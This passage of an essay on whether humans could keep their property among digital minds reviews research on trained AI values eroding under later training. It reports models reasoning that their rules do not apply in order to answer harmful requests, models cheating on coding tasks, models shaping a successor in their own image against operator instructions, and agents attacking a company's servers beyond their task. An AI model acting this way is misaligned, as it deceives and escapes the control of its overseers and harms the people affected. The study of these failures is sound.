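Developers can give AI models new values, but later training can weaken those values. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model to follow a constitution that included rules against causing harm and cheating on evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Without the constitution training, the share of harmful answers on similar test questions rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With the constitution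 training, the share was 60% after 60 steps, but by 120 steps there was little difference between the models. Reminding the models of the constitution did not restore their refusals.

In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models first reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers after the same rewards. Digital minds trained to respect human property might also keep the rule but find reasons why a particular seizure didn't break it. Japan's Supreme Court did something similar when it decided that nearly worthless payments to landlords were "just compensation".

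Some of the constitution training did last. After being rewarded for cheating on coding tasks, the models still cheated less than the original model on a set of written tasks. The earlier studies that Khursheed and colleagues review are also mixed. Some found that trained values persisted, while another found that a small amount of conflicting training data erased them. A leading developer might do better than these experiments on a small model, but larger models have also broken rules they knew. OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was outside the scope of their task.

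Explaining why a rule matters may help. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training can instil a trait such as caution, and that its results are consistent with other work in which explanations of values carried over to new situations better than bare rules did. But its results were weaker on one family of models, and Khursheed and colleagues found that giving reasons made little difference once they rewarded the opposite behaviour.

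Shulman and Bostrom's plan also requires each generation to pass on its values. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to identify with something, such as their weights or goals, and then gave them influence over a successor. When the successor could share that identity, the models made it a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instructions. If the first generation respected human property, this tendency could preserve that respect in later generations, but it would also make mistakes in the first generation's values hard to correct.

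Competition could change which values most digital minds hold, even if most minds copied their values perfectly. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models AIs that leave more descendants when they score well on tests. Suppose 99% of digital minds respect human property, and the other 1% leave 10% more copies per generation because they spend no effort on it. The second group would become the majority after 49 generations, or about four years if each generation lasted a month.

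Human property might survive even if AIs have no special loyalty to humans. Under the essay *On owning galaxies*, one commenter argues that companies will probably keep training AIs to follow published rules, such as obeying national law, and that the existing economic order could then continue. Another replies that models still cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed the rules. Even an AI that always obeyed the law would enforce a new law that taxed human property away.

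### How property could erode without a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose their property even if AIs never planned to take it, because states would no longer need people. Duvenaud cites an account that Prussia began educating its people in the eighteenth century because armies with muskets needed large numbers of trained men. He expects the process to reverse once machines do the work and the fighting.

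States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. Duvenaud contrasts Norway, which shares its oil wealth widely, with Saudi Arabia, where the rulers' many relatives hold comfortable posts that they can lose by causing trouble. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, so people may be able to protect themselves by building good institutions early. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials, and a state run by digital minds would not need humans in those roles.

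Public payments could replace wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Duvenaud adds that the rest of society might come to see a family living on an acre as "criminally decadent" if the same resources could support millions of digital minds. He points out that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses too big for them.

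In the worst case Kulveit and colleagues describe, businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that people need because human customers have become a tiny part of the market. This seems unlikely if humans keep even a small share of a very large economy. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01% of spending would equal all spending today. That should be enough to keep farms in business unless land and energy had become far more expensive.

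Davidson doubts that humans as a whole would lose their wealth if AIs served their owners faithfully. If AIs earned no more than they cost to run, the income would go to people who owned capital, and AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned more, governments could tax their wages. This gives little reassurance to people who own no capital, and Davidson expects a small number of people to end up with most of the wealth. Davidson thinks this is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power while AIs remain faithful.

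Davidson also expects that a gradual problem would give people time to respond, and that truthful AIs would warn them about it. Duvenaud agrees that good advice is the main reason for hope, but notes that people have seen wars coming and still failed to prevent them. Governments and companies might also keep the most capable AIs for themselves and give everyone else weaker versions.

Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expected to lose their livelihoods would organize to resist, and might slow AI down or change its course. But Jedlička expects this to bring serious conflict, so resistance would not necessarily make property safer. Duvenaud admits to having no conclusive argument that humans would fail to collect some small rent forever, and says only that they would be very vulnerable.

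### What copying, design and speed change

Past cases are better evidence of which conditions protected owners than of how likely humans are to keep their property. The commitment problem, for example, would arise with digital minds too. But every majority in the case histories consisted of people who grew old, raised children and needed other people's work. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society that did not depend on human participation, so a count of how many declining groups kept their land is weak evidence about such a society.

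Copying weakens any protection that depends on skilled people being slow to replace. Zimbabwe took about 18 years to rebuild its tobacco harvest, but digital minds could copy a skilled farmer as soon as they had trained one. Copying could also shorten digital minds' lives. Shulman and Bostrom expect outdated minds to be erased often, under economic pressure, so that newer ones can run on the same hardware. A mind that expected to last a month would have little reason to fear a precedent that might do harm in ten years, unless it cared about its successors.

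The way digital minds are designed could help or harm humans, and history offers little evidence about either possibility. Governments have tried to shape people's loyalties through schools and propaganda, but those people already had families, memories and interests of their own. A developer might succeed in shaping the loyalties of digital minds where governments failed with people, or might make a mistake that is repeated in a billion copies.

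The speed of digital minds would affect any protection that works through delay or fear of later punishment. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. For a mind running 1,000 times faster, a calendar year would feel like 1,000 years. If it discounted the future by 5% for each year it experienced, a punishment one calendar year away would barely deter it. Other digital minds could retaliate fast enough to deter it, but humans who went to court might take 17 years, as the Californios did to secure their land titles, and that would feel like 17,000 years to the other side.
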